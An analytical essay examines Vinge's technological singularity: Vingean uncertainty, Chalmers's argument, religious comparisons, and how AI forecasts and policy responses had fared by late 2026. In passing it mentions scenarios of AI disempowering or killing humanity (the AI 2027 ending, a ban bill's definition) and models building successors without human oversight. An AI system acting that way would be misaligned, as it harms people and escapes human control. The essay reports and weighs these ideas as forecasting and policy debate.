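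Suppose an onlooker rated 1,200 watches the game. Against A, she could expect to score about one point in ten thousand games. Even if she could guess A's next move half the time, which is generous, and her guesses succeeded or failed independently, her chance of naming all of A's moves in a forty-move game would be about one in a trillion. But she can work out A's expected score from the two players' ratings without looking at the board.

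Arbital, a website about AI alignment, calls this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty" in an entry of the same name. As an agent becomes more capable, we become less confident about exactly what it will do and more confident about how things will end. The entry explicitly rejects the idea that people can know nothing about beings smarter than they are.

Someone can't work out who will win a chess game by adding up beliefs about individual moves. Suppose a weak player assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves at every turn. If she has no idea what it will play, she might give each of twenty legal moves 5 percent. Now suppose a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to her probabilities. She has the same expectations about each program's next move, but she has a fair chance of beating RandomBlue and expects to lose to Deep Blue, because she believes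 Deep Blue chooses its moves to help it win.

That belief also changes how she should react to surprises. If Deep Blue makes a move that she thought very unlikely, the move is probably good for a reason she missed, and she should expect to do worse than before. The same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Yudkowsky, in *Expected Creative Surprises*, wrote that the more a superior player's moves surprised him, the more confident he became of losing. One of his readers replied that a completely random opponent is just as surprising, but each surprise makes the reader more confident of winning. One therefore needs some idea of how competent the other player is before one can learn anything from a surprise.

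Yudkowsky gives the example of being in a city he doesn't know while a friend drives him to the airport. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. He needs to know only that the friend wants him to catch the flight, drives well enough and knows the way, so he can make the prediction without knowing where the trip starts. Most scientific prediction works differently. An astronomer, for example, starts with the present positions of the planets and works forward step by step.

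The limit on predicting actions is less strict than it sounds. Yampolskiy (2019) presents it as an impossibility result in *Unpredictability of AI*, but a beginner can predict a grandmaster's next move when only one move is legal. Anyone with a copy of a chess program and the same computer can run it to see what it will play. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* therefore says only that a programmer can no longer predict the program's exact moves without a machine's help. In a game as simple as tic-tac-toe, people already know the best play, so no machine can surprise them by playing better.

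### When nobody knows the goal

The onlooker's forecast assumes, perhaps without her noticing, that both players are trying to win. Suppose she hears that a gambler may have paid A to lose, and she thinks this is as likely as not. A strong player who wants to lose can always do so, so A's expected score falls from 0.99 to about 0.5. A is as skillful as before, but she can no longer predict the winner from the ratings, because skill makes a player very likely to get what he wants and she doesn't know what A wants.

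In chess, the rules fix both the goal and what the players may do to reach it. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice who can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board still knows that it won't knock the board over. A superhuman mind acting in the world has no comparable list of legal moves. Chess ratings also summarize many earlier games, whereas the first superhuman mind would have no record at that level.

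An observer can still infer something about an agent without knowing its goal. In an example from Arbital, explorers find a giant alien machine. They could guess from its metal pipes that the builders wanted something hard that would keep its shape, and from its superconducting cables that they wanted to move electrical power efficiently. They could recognize good engineering without knowing what the machine was for. Agents with very different goals often need the same means, such as energy and materials, which makes their behavior partly predictable. Yudkowsky told Horgan that he expected the convergence of superintelligences on such means to be "partial but not total", because a designer who understood enough could build an exception.

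This leaves people uncertain about the aftermath for a different reason from the one Vinge usually gave, which was that people could no more follow a superhuman mind's thinking than a goldfish can follow theirs. A passenger who can't follow her driver's thinking can still be confident of reaching the airport if she knows the driver wants to go there, but she has good reason to worry if she doesn't know where the driver wants to go. Bostrom's 1998 proposal to forecast the later world from its builders' values also depends on knowing goals, not on following the machine's thinking. It would give people a reason to try to shape that world, but only if the builders could reliably choose the machine's goal.

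The argument from competition also requires some foresight of this kind. Vinge thought that companies and armies would build ever more capable machines because each advance brought an advantage. These builders must therefore expect the machines to do something useful for them. Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to predict its moves to get a program that would win. A buyer who believed that the results were as unpredictable as the moves would have no reason to pay for such a program.

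### A conditional conclusion

Vinge wrote in 1993 that the singularity would happen if it could. Chalmers was more guarded. His three premises lead from human-level AI to AI beyond any person and then to superintelligence. Each holds only "absent defeaters", so he did not claim that superintelligence will come whatever people do. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, a much slower timetable than Vinge's.

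Chalmers gave two reasons for the first premise. The brain seems to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to imitate any machine in enough detail to reproduce its behavior. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. But if some of the brain's work isn't mechanical, people may not be able to copy it, and evolution may have needed extraordinary luck. Chalmers thought both possibilities unlikely.

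For the second premise, he argued that people will probably create human-level AI by a method that they can then improve. Some methods don't allow this. People already create human-level intelligence by having children, he noted, but having better sex doesn't make the children more intelligent. Copying a brain more exactly would also stop helping at some point, but people can nearly always improve a learning program.

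The third premise is Good's argument, which Chalmers thought depends most on the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought diminishing returns were the most serious threat to this assumption. But he pointed out that Alan Turing differed fairly little from an average person, yet could design a computer when the average person could design nothing of importance. This comparison supports the assumption less than it seems to, because Turing's ideas also depended on his training and on other people's mathematics.

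A conclusion that depends on several likely steps can be less likely than any one of them. If each of the three premises has an independent 90 percent chance of being true when there are no defeaters, the chance that all three are true is 73 percent. If there is also a 75 percent chance of no defeaters, the probability of reaching superintelligence by this route is about 55 percent. These numbers are illustrative. Chalmers gave human-level AI a little more than even odds of arriving before 2100, and wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

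He thought the most likely defeaters were unwillingness and deliberate prevention. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent the research, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first. This is the competition argument again, made by people whose profession is to think about rivals. But their agreement is evidence only of what one group of officers expected, not of what a frightened government would do.

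The more awkward defeater is that machines more intelligent than people, once they exist, might not want to create their successors, either because people designed them that way or because they see that doing so is against their interests. To be confident that superintelligence will follow, one must be confident about what those machines will choose. So someone who thinks superhuman minds are absolutely unpredictable can be sure, at most, that the first of them will exist. Chalmers considered the reply that a single machine with a strong desire for more intelligent successors would be enough. He thought this might be right if that machine came first, but that otherwise other machines might be able to stop it.

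Some people deny that there is any single quality called intelligence, so Chalmers also restated the argument for any ability that helps a system create others with more of the same ability, as skill at programming plausibly does. On this version, that ability will grow enormously, absent defeaters. Whether other abilities will grow with it is a separate question for each of them. His list includes doing science, making weapons, bringing about world peace and being happy, and he thought the case was better for science than for happiness. A person could therefore be nearly certain of an explosion in programming skill and still not know whether the world that followed would be peaceful.

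Like Bostrom, he expected the outcome to depend largely on the superintelligence's values, though he warned that attributing any values to such systems might be a mistake.

### The comparison with religious prophecy

The claim that a great transformation is certain, near and beyond description reminds many people of religion. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* called the singularity "the rapture for nerds". The novelist Cory Doctorow, introducing an interview with Kurzweil in *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, said he couldn't tell whether the singularity was a technical belief system or a spiritual one. Scholars of religion have also studied the resemblance. Geraci and Robinson's *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* presents papers on topics including hope and despair among people who want to transcend human limits, and a theologian's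 response to the idea of copying minds into computers. Robert Geraci has long argued that writers such as Moravec and Kurzweil follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a perfect world replaces a troubled one and people receive new and better bodies.

Two of Vinge's commentators had made the comparison in 1998. One of them, the novelist David Brin, placed the singularity in a long line of hopes that knowledge or technology would lift people to a higher state. Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, nuclear power and space colonies had inspired similar hopes. He thought these movements often came with contempt for ordinary society. Yet Brin considered a singularity of some kind very likely, because he thought weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that humanity would have to become much wiser or perish. That danger is a reason to want more wisdom, but it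 doesn't make people more likely to gain it.

Max More found in the idea of the singularity both technological excitement and the essence of Christian hopes for the end of the world. He concluded that an idea with so much emotional power needed especially careful examination. His objections to a sudden singularity concerned experiments, money and slow institutions, and did not depend on what believers hope for.

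In one respect, Vinge's singularity is less like biblical prophecy than people suppose. In the Gospel of Matthew nobody knows the day or the hour, but the Book of Revelation describes the new Jerusalem down to the measurement of its wall. Vinge instead gave a range of dates and called what follows unknowable. Kurzweil, who gives a date and also describes life afterward, is closer to William Miller, the American preacher who told his followers in the 1840s when Christ would return.

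Horgan called the singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracts people from climate change, war and inequality, and asked Yudkowsky why this view was wrong. Yudkowsky answered that Horgan was trying to forecast facts about the world "by psychoanalyzing people". Whether a self-improving machine will find enough further improvements to keep going or will fizzle out, he argued, depends on facts about algorithms. Some people would be escapist in either case, so their escapism is hardly evidence. He compared the question to a child's belief that there are goblins in the closet, which can be tested by looking in the closet, however foolish the belief may seem.

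The reply is sound, though limited. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that an excited movement would form around the idea, whether or not an intelligence explosion were really coming. Seeing such a movement should then leave anyone's opinion unchanged. Even if the chance were only 60 percent with an explosion coming and 80 percent without one, seeing the movement should lower the odds of an explosion by just a quarter.

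Horgan's charge does weaken testimony as evidence. If people believe in the singularity because they want to live forever, the number of believers is not evidence for it, and the same goes for critics who reject it because it sounds religious. In both cases one has to assess the arguments themselves.

Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, made a more serious charge, that people who believe in the singularity do so on faith because it has neither rational nor empirical evidence in its favor. They added that although religious thinkers have taken fideists such as Kierkegaard seriously, Descartes, Pascal and Leibniz would have regarded fideism as little more than wishful thinking. But Chalmers had published a rational argument for the singularity the year before, with premises that people can dispute one at a time, and the growth of computing is empirical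 evidence, even if Kurzweil overstated it. The charge is much fairer when applied to anyone who was certain that the singularity would come by a given year, since neither the argument nor the data supported certainty.

Followers of a prophecy can often explain away its failure, which matters for judging a forecast. The unknowability claim makes this easier. If nobody can say what the world will look like after the singularity, somebody can always maintain that it has already happened without people recognizing it. To prevent this, a forecaster has to describe the arrival itself in terms that an observer could check.

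Vinge was more alert to these dangers than many of his readers. In his reply to Brin, he wrote that he suspected he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met some inner need. He thought that any thinker who denied having such a bias was at the very least deceiving himself. He replied more sharply to Yudkowsky, who had argued in 1998 that the singularity was both inevitable and good. Vinge admitted that he wanted to say "Yes, yes!", but he had noticed how much power comes from pairing "Good Thing" with "Inevitable Tide of Time". Many of the most successful ideologies had combined the two, whether or not their claims were true.

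Calling the singularity both good and inevitable persuades people because it leaves them no reason to resist. Those who doubt that the change is good are told they can't stop it, while anyone who doubts that it is coming is told to help it along. But each claim needs its own evidence, and the claim that the singularity is good is especially hard to support if its results are unknowable, because calling it good means forecasting them. Yudkowsky later gave up that claim, telling Horgan that good outcomes do not come by default and would take hard work, though he still thought an intelligence explosion probable.

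Vinge added that two such claims are sometimes both true. He advised watching events and comparing them with the scenarios people had imagined.

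## How the dates and the claim of inevitability have held up

By December 2026, anyone who took Vinge's advice to watch events could compare more than sixty years of dated forecasts with what had happened.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Years ahead | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1962 | An intelligent machine around 1978 | 16 | Wrong |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine by 2000, more probably than not | 35 | Did not happen |
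| Solomonoff | 1985 | Machines that far outdo all computer scientists together, mid-2010s to mid-2040s | 30 to 60 | Open |
| Vinge | 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023 | 30 | Doubtful |
| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | 12 to 37 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | AI of human level around 2029 | 24 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | The singularity in 2045 | 40 | Open |

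At the end of the twentieth century, the most famous victory by a machine was Deep Blue's at chess, and Deep Blue could only play chess. Good had said only that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the century, so its absence doesn't prove that his odds were unreasonable, but it counts against them. If he meant 60 percent and a skeptic had said 10 percent, then Good gave the actual outcome a probability of 40 percent and the skeptic gave it 90 percent. Someone who had trusted both equally should afterward trust the skeptic a little more than twice as much as Good.

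Vinge set two deadlines in one essay. The first gave people thirty years to acquire the technological means for the singularity, and it passed in March 2023. Whether they met it depends on what counts as having the means. Companies were already training neural networks, programs that learn from examples, on large clusters of chips, and they have since gone much further with the same general approach. But nobody knew in 2023 that it would go so far. People were then mocking the best models for failing to multiply numbers reliably, as the forum writer djbinder recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). The second deadline, for the singularity itself, is four years away.

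Kurzweil repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), but hardware has fallen behind the curve on which he based them. He projected that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for one human brain, by about 2023. The fastest consumer graphics card of that year, Nvidia's RTX 4090, cost $1,599 and did about 8 × 10^13 standard calculations per second. Per dollar, that is nearly 400 times less than he projected, or about 50 times less counting the low-precision arithmetic that AI models mostly use. AI has still advanced fast enough to keep 2029 plausible, largely because companies train each model on many thousands of chips. If Kurzweil turns out to be right about 2029, that will therefore be only limited evidence for the curve.

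### Always twenty years away

A common joke is that AI is always about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They used 257 predictions about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had collected from literature going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine of roughly human ability. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each to a single median date and compared it with the year in which the forecaster wrote. Forecasters most often placed AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another joke, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths.

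A spreadsheet error produced their finding that experts' dates looked just like those of non-experts, which many people would find the most damaging result. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains the error, and both researchers agree that they made it. They thought one column marked experts, but it marked forecasts that rested on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison.

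Armstrong then broke down the same data by profession. Among people working on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as versatile as a person, 54 percent of forecasts fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The figure was 47 percent for futurists, 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for everyone else, half of whose forecasts were more than 75 years ahead. Each group is small, but people who choose to work on a goal seem to expect it sooner, either because they know more or because optimists choose such work.

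If forecasters in 1965, 1985 and 2005 all say "about twenty years", the figure reflects their habits more than the state of AI. The next such forecast could still be correct, because forecasters who always say "twenty years" would eventually be right. Vinge and Kurzweil at least did not keep moving their dates. Kurzweil's 2029 was 24 years away in 2005 and five years away when he repeated it, so he risks being plainly wrong. Both men also used a model, however rough. A later paper on five famous predictions, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), concluded that models do better than experts' unaided judgment and that experts are generally overconfident.

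### Which parts of the definition have come true

Vinge's singularity begins with an intelligence greater than human. That intelligence drives progress, including the design of still better minds, and people's existing models of human affairs fail. So far these developments have come separately, though they could have come all at once.

Machines now surpass people at finding mathematical proofs. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given one of its models. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model completely solved 63 percent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 percent. Of the 372, 42 percent came with complete certificates from Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. At least three results were good enough to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics.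 The average result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with its internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. In early December, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The yearly rate was at least seventy times the earlier average. This pace can't last long, because the list would run out in about a year.

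These machines seem closer to Vinge's weak superhumanity than to his strong kind. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer wrote that two of OpenAI's solutions, to very different problems, used a favorite trick of his and the two papers that had grown out of it. He was stunned, but he could recognize what the model had done, as Vinge's goldfish could not have. In the same collection, Tim Santens wrote that he had thought another result "complete science fiction", meaning that it had seemed far away, but he evidently understood what it was.

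Good's ultraintelligent machine also had to surpass everyone at every intellectual activity, which is much more than being better than people at finding proofs. AI does not yet surpass everyone at designing machines, the activity on which he based the intelligence explosion. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI models now produced most of the leading AI companies' software, though four years earlier they could hardly program at all. But a model can write code without deciding what to try or judging whether it worked, so the share of code that models write is a poor measure of the share of research they do.

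In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (late 2026), Amodei described a range of ways to use AI to improve AI. At one end, companies have for years used models to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other, which he calls full recursive self-improvement, a model would build its successor, and that successor the next, without human intervention or understanding. He wrote that AI could not yet do this but might soon. Early that year, in a passage that Glenn Lockwood quotes, he had said that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation on its own.

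AI's effect on progress outside mathematics is harder to measure. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) gives figures for software flaws. For cURL and OpenSSL, two programs that much of the internet relies on, most of the extra flaws reported in 2026 were explicitly credited to AI. For Firefox and Microsoft's products, AI was credited with only a small part of the rise. The number of flaws that attackers are known to exploit grew much more slowly than the number recorded. So AI has probably sped up the discovery of flaws more than it has changed how dangerous they are.

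Existing models of human affairs still work tolerably well. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic sold shares on the stock market, a senator introduced a bill to restrain the AI industry, and the president announced a voluntary agreement with its leaders. A historian of railroads or nuclear power would find these events familiar. By Vinge's definition, people have created greater-than-human intelligence in some fields, but the runaway and the break in human affairs that he predicted have not happened.

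### The signs Vinge told people to watch for

In 1993 Vinge expected machines to take over increasingly high-level work as the singularity approached. This sign has clearly appeared, at least in mathematics and programming. The mathematics programs and design software of his day relieved people of drudgery. Now a machine can find the answers, the part of a mathematician's work that wins prizes, while people choose the questions and explain the results.

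Another sign was lasting technological unemployment, which Vinge specified in 1998 had to be true and persistent, not just jobs moving between sectors. Nobody can confirm that yet. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), dated a drastic speed-up in AI to roughly the summer of 2026, and even severe job losses since then would be too recent to distinguish from a recession or a slow adjustment. He still listed serious economic disruption among the risks ahead. The AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, also places the automation of nearly all white-collar work in the future.

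Vinge named a related sign that people have mostly forgotten. He expected that the most effective research organizations would no longer be short of scientists and engineers. This is beginning to come true for a company that can buy a new theorem for less than $1,000. But one reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from improving its models to making them safe, and counted this as a sacrifice. It would be a small one if skilled people were no longer scarce.

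Vinge also thought that ideas would spread ever faster. When he started writing, a radical idea took decades to reach the general culture, and by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be getting old. His own idea spread more slowly. He had predicted that the singularity would become a commonplace as it came closer, and Fortune (2026) reported in July, 33 years later, that remarks by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had drawn new attention to a word once associated mostly with science fiction. AI policy proposals can move much faster. In September 2026 Amodei called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, with roughly the access that employees have, and within weeks a White House accord recommended similar steps. These two examples point in opposite directions and are too few to show a trend, and Vinge never said how to measure one.

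The sign he offered most tentatively, a turn from deterministic engineering to methods more like biology, has held up best. In 2012, within the ten or fifteen years he had suggested in 1998, a neural network trained on labeled photographs won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Amodei now writes that keeping control of a model depends on how carefully a company trains it and how well people can look inside it to see what it is doing. This would not apply to a program whose every line an engineer had written for a known purpose.

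Vinge missed one useful combination, though, in which an AI system that nobody fully understands writes a proof and Lean, which is ordinary, deterministic software, checks it. A mathematician can then rely on the result without trusting the system that produced it. This works because a proof is easy to check once it is written, which is not true of a business plan or a peace treaty.

### How far ahead forecasters now see

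In 1993 writers told Vinge that an "opaque wall" hid everything beyond the next few decades, but by 2025 people were writing detailed forecasts of the years in which he had expected the singularity.

In June 2025, Sam Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He added that the world was so far much less strange than it seemed it should be. A traveler who crosses a black hole's event horizon notices nothing but can't turn back, so the image suits Altman better than it would suit Vinge. In that sentence, Altman is claiming that the singularity has become inevitable, but he leaves open what will follow.

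Altman expected AI to produce new insights in 2026 and robots to do useful work in the physical world in 2027. Judging by AI's results in mathematics, the first forecast was right. For the 2030s he predicted very abundant intelligence and energy, and said people would still love their families and swim in lakes, which have never depended on technology. He found it hard even to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035. His forecasts are precise for the first two years and general after that, and he says little about who would hold power. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* treats his essay as a serious attempt to inform that is also meant to persuade, and Altman runs a company that sells the technology.

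*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is much more specific. It narrates 2027 almost month by month. An AI surpasses the best human programmers in March, and superintelligence exists by the end of the year. The story then splits into two endings. In one, people slow down in time and a small group keeps control of the machines. In the other, they race on, and by 2030 the machines have killed nearly everyone. *AI 2027* warns that its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it.

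The split comes where Vingean uncertainty implies it should. The authors were fairly confident that a superintelligence would get what it wanted, so the later history depends on its goals, which they did not know. They could continue past that point only by assuming an answer, and then writing a second version with the opposite assumption.

At the end of 2025 the project also moved its dates, publishing a new model that put the full automation of programming several years later than the scenario had. By December 2026, Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), was giving the midpoints of wide probability distributions for the arrival of an AI that could take over all AI research and of one that could do nearly all white-collar work. Distributions are less vivid than a month-by-month story, but they let a reader see how unsure the forecaster is.

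In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse mostly avoided dating events within the transition. They argued that AI able to do research could bring a century of technological progress in a decade or less. They asked readers to imagine the discoveries and upheavals of the past hundred years happening in ten, while institutions and human deliberation ran at their usual speed. They listed problems such a decade would bring, including new weapons of mass destruction, governments that use AI to entrench themselves, a race for resources in space, and digital minds that might deserve moral concern. They didn't say in what order the problems would come or how people would solve them. They thought some could wait until AI was able to help, but people would have to settle others beforehand because early decisions might be impossible to reverse.

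That is a real forecast about the aftermath, and anyone who holds the strong form of the unknowability claim must reject it. It's also much easier to make than Altman's or *AI 2027*'s, because it would be largely right even if only some of the listed problems appeared. Nobody can yet check the parts of these forecasts that cover the period after superintelligence arrives. A detailed account of the 2030s shows that people can imagine that period, but it doesn't show that they have imagined it accurately.

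The people closest to the change are often the least confident about predicting it. In the guest post *Open problems, open mathematics* (September 22, 2026), the mathematician Auffinger wrote that no one could predict where mathematicians would be in two years, "or even three months". Two weeks later OpenAI released its 372 results, and within two months the Riemann hypothesis had been resolved. Forecasters had good reason to expect AI to solve hard problems around this time, but nobody could say which ones, or what would then happen to mathematics as a profession. The limit of prediction is about three months for some questions and well over a decade for others.

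### Relinquishment

Vinge's version of the competition argument was that laws against automation merely let someone else achieve it first. Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, was the first prominent person from the computer industry to call for stopping anyway. A conversation with Kurzweil in 1998 had alarmed him. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* published in April 2000, he argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were dangerous in a way that nuclear weapons were not, because their products might copy themselves and small groups might make them without rare materials or large factories. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research, and cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons and the treaties that followed as proof that this was possible.

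Kurzweil accepted relinquishment only in narrow cases, such as nanomachines that can copy themselves in the open environment. He replied that giving up whole fields would deny sick people cures and take a totalitarian state to enforce. He added that it would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it.

Joy's precedent, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, supports both him and Kurzweil. Most countries that signed it never built such weapons, though many had little wish to. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history. A ban on AI would therefore need inspection, and here Kurzweil's objection is weaker than it was for Joy's technologies, because training a leading model takes enormous data centers, which are far harder to hide than a laboratory. But methods improve, and some years from now a much smaller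 group may be able to train a model that only a giant company can train today. A ban enforced through data centers would delay such models, and it would have to become stricter over time.

No government tried the relinquishment Joy proposed, so there is little evidence from the years since 2000 about whether it would have worked. Those years do show how little a warning achieves when everyone would have to give up something valuable and nobody has a reason to go first.

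### A proposed ban

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligence in the United States. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to twenty years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

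The definition has the same problem as Vinge's, and a prosecutor would need a much more precise one than a futurist does. Depending on who chooses the tasks, "a broad range" might already describe the best models of 2026, or might not describe anything for years.

The sponsors accept part of the competition argument, because the bill would commit the United States to seek a worldwide ban through treaties, alliances and export controls. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress and that President Donald Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms Trump offered AI companies later that month as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and regulating themselves.

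Vinge claimed that progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and was in deadly fear of it. The fate of this bill can't test that claim, because the American government is not in deadly fear. The present obstacle to a ban is that those in power don't want one, and their opinion could change after an election or a disaster. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that people should not be playing such games. If even some participants in the race want it stopped, they may welcome a rule that binds their rivals too.

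### A six-week delay

Two months later, one of the competitors slowed down on its own when Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its aims match what people intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

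Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. One company gave up that much of its lead, although a simple reading of the competition argument implies that none would. This shows that competition still allows a leading company to wait, but only for about as long as it is ahead.

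Amodei also thinks that competition can encourage caution, which he calls a race to the top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies become much more interested in adopting the practice. This counters Vinge's claim that rivalry always favors the less restricted machine, but only for precautions that attract staff or customers. A long delay seems less likely to attract either. Amodei also admits that the company in front, which has the most influence on the others, makes the whole field go faster.

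The delay will probably have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland reported that the AI Futures Project's model estimated a median postponement of two to three days, or about 6 percent of the six-week delay. He thought this estimate was slightly too low. The company's other research continues during the delay, so the company can presumably start the delayed training run with better methods and make up most of the lost time.

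Anthropic's other measure would do more, though it sounds smaller. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Lifland estimated that if Anthropic kept to this throughout the takeoff, it would delay an AI able to take over all AI research by about two weeks, and one able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

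A waiting period works better than the delayed training run because it applies to every turn of the feedback loop instead of only one. It also rules out growth to infinity at a finite date, because 60 days between generations allows no more than about six a year, however clever the machines become. The machines could still improve enormously, since the waiting period doesn't limit how much better each generation is than the last.

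Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much more than this is possible. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Like Vinge in his avalanche comparison, he holds that people can't prevent the event but can influence how it turns out. He therefore rejects the picture of AI as a throw of dice with a set chance of disaster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

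Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate a slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as America could without losing. His plan assumes that the two governments might agree to suspend their competition, and the pause and negotiations would test whether they would.

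Nobody has made that attempt. In October 2026 Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), although his government had taken steps the month before to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.
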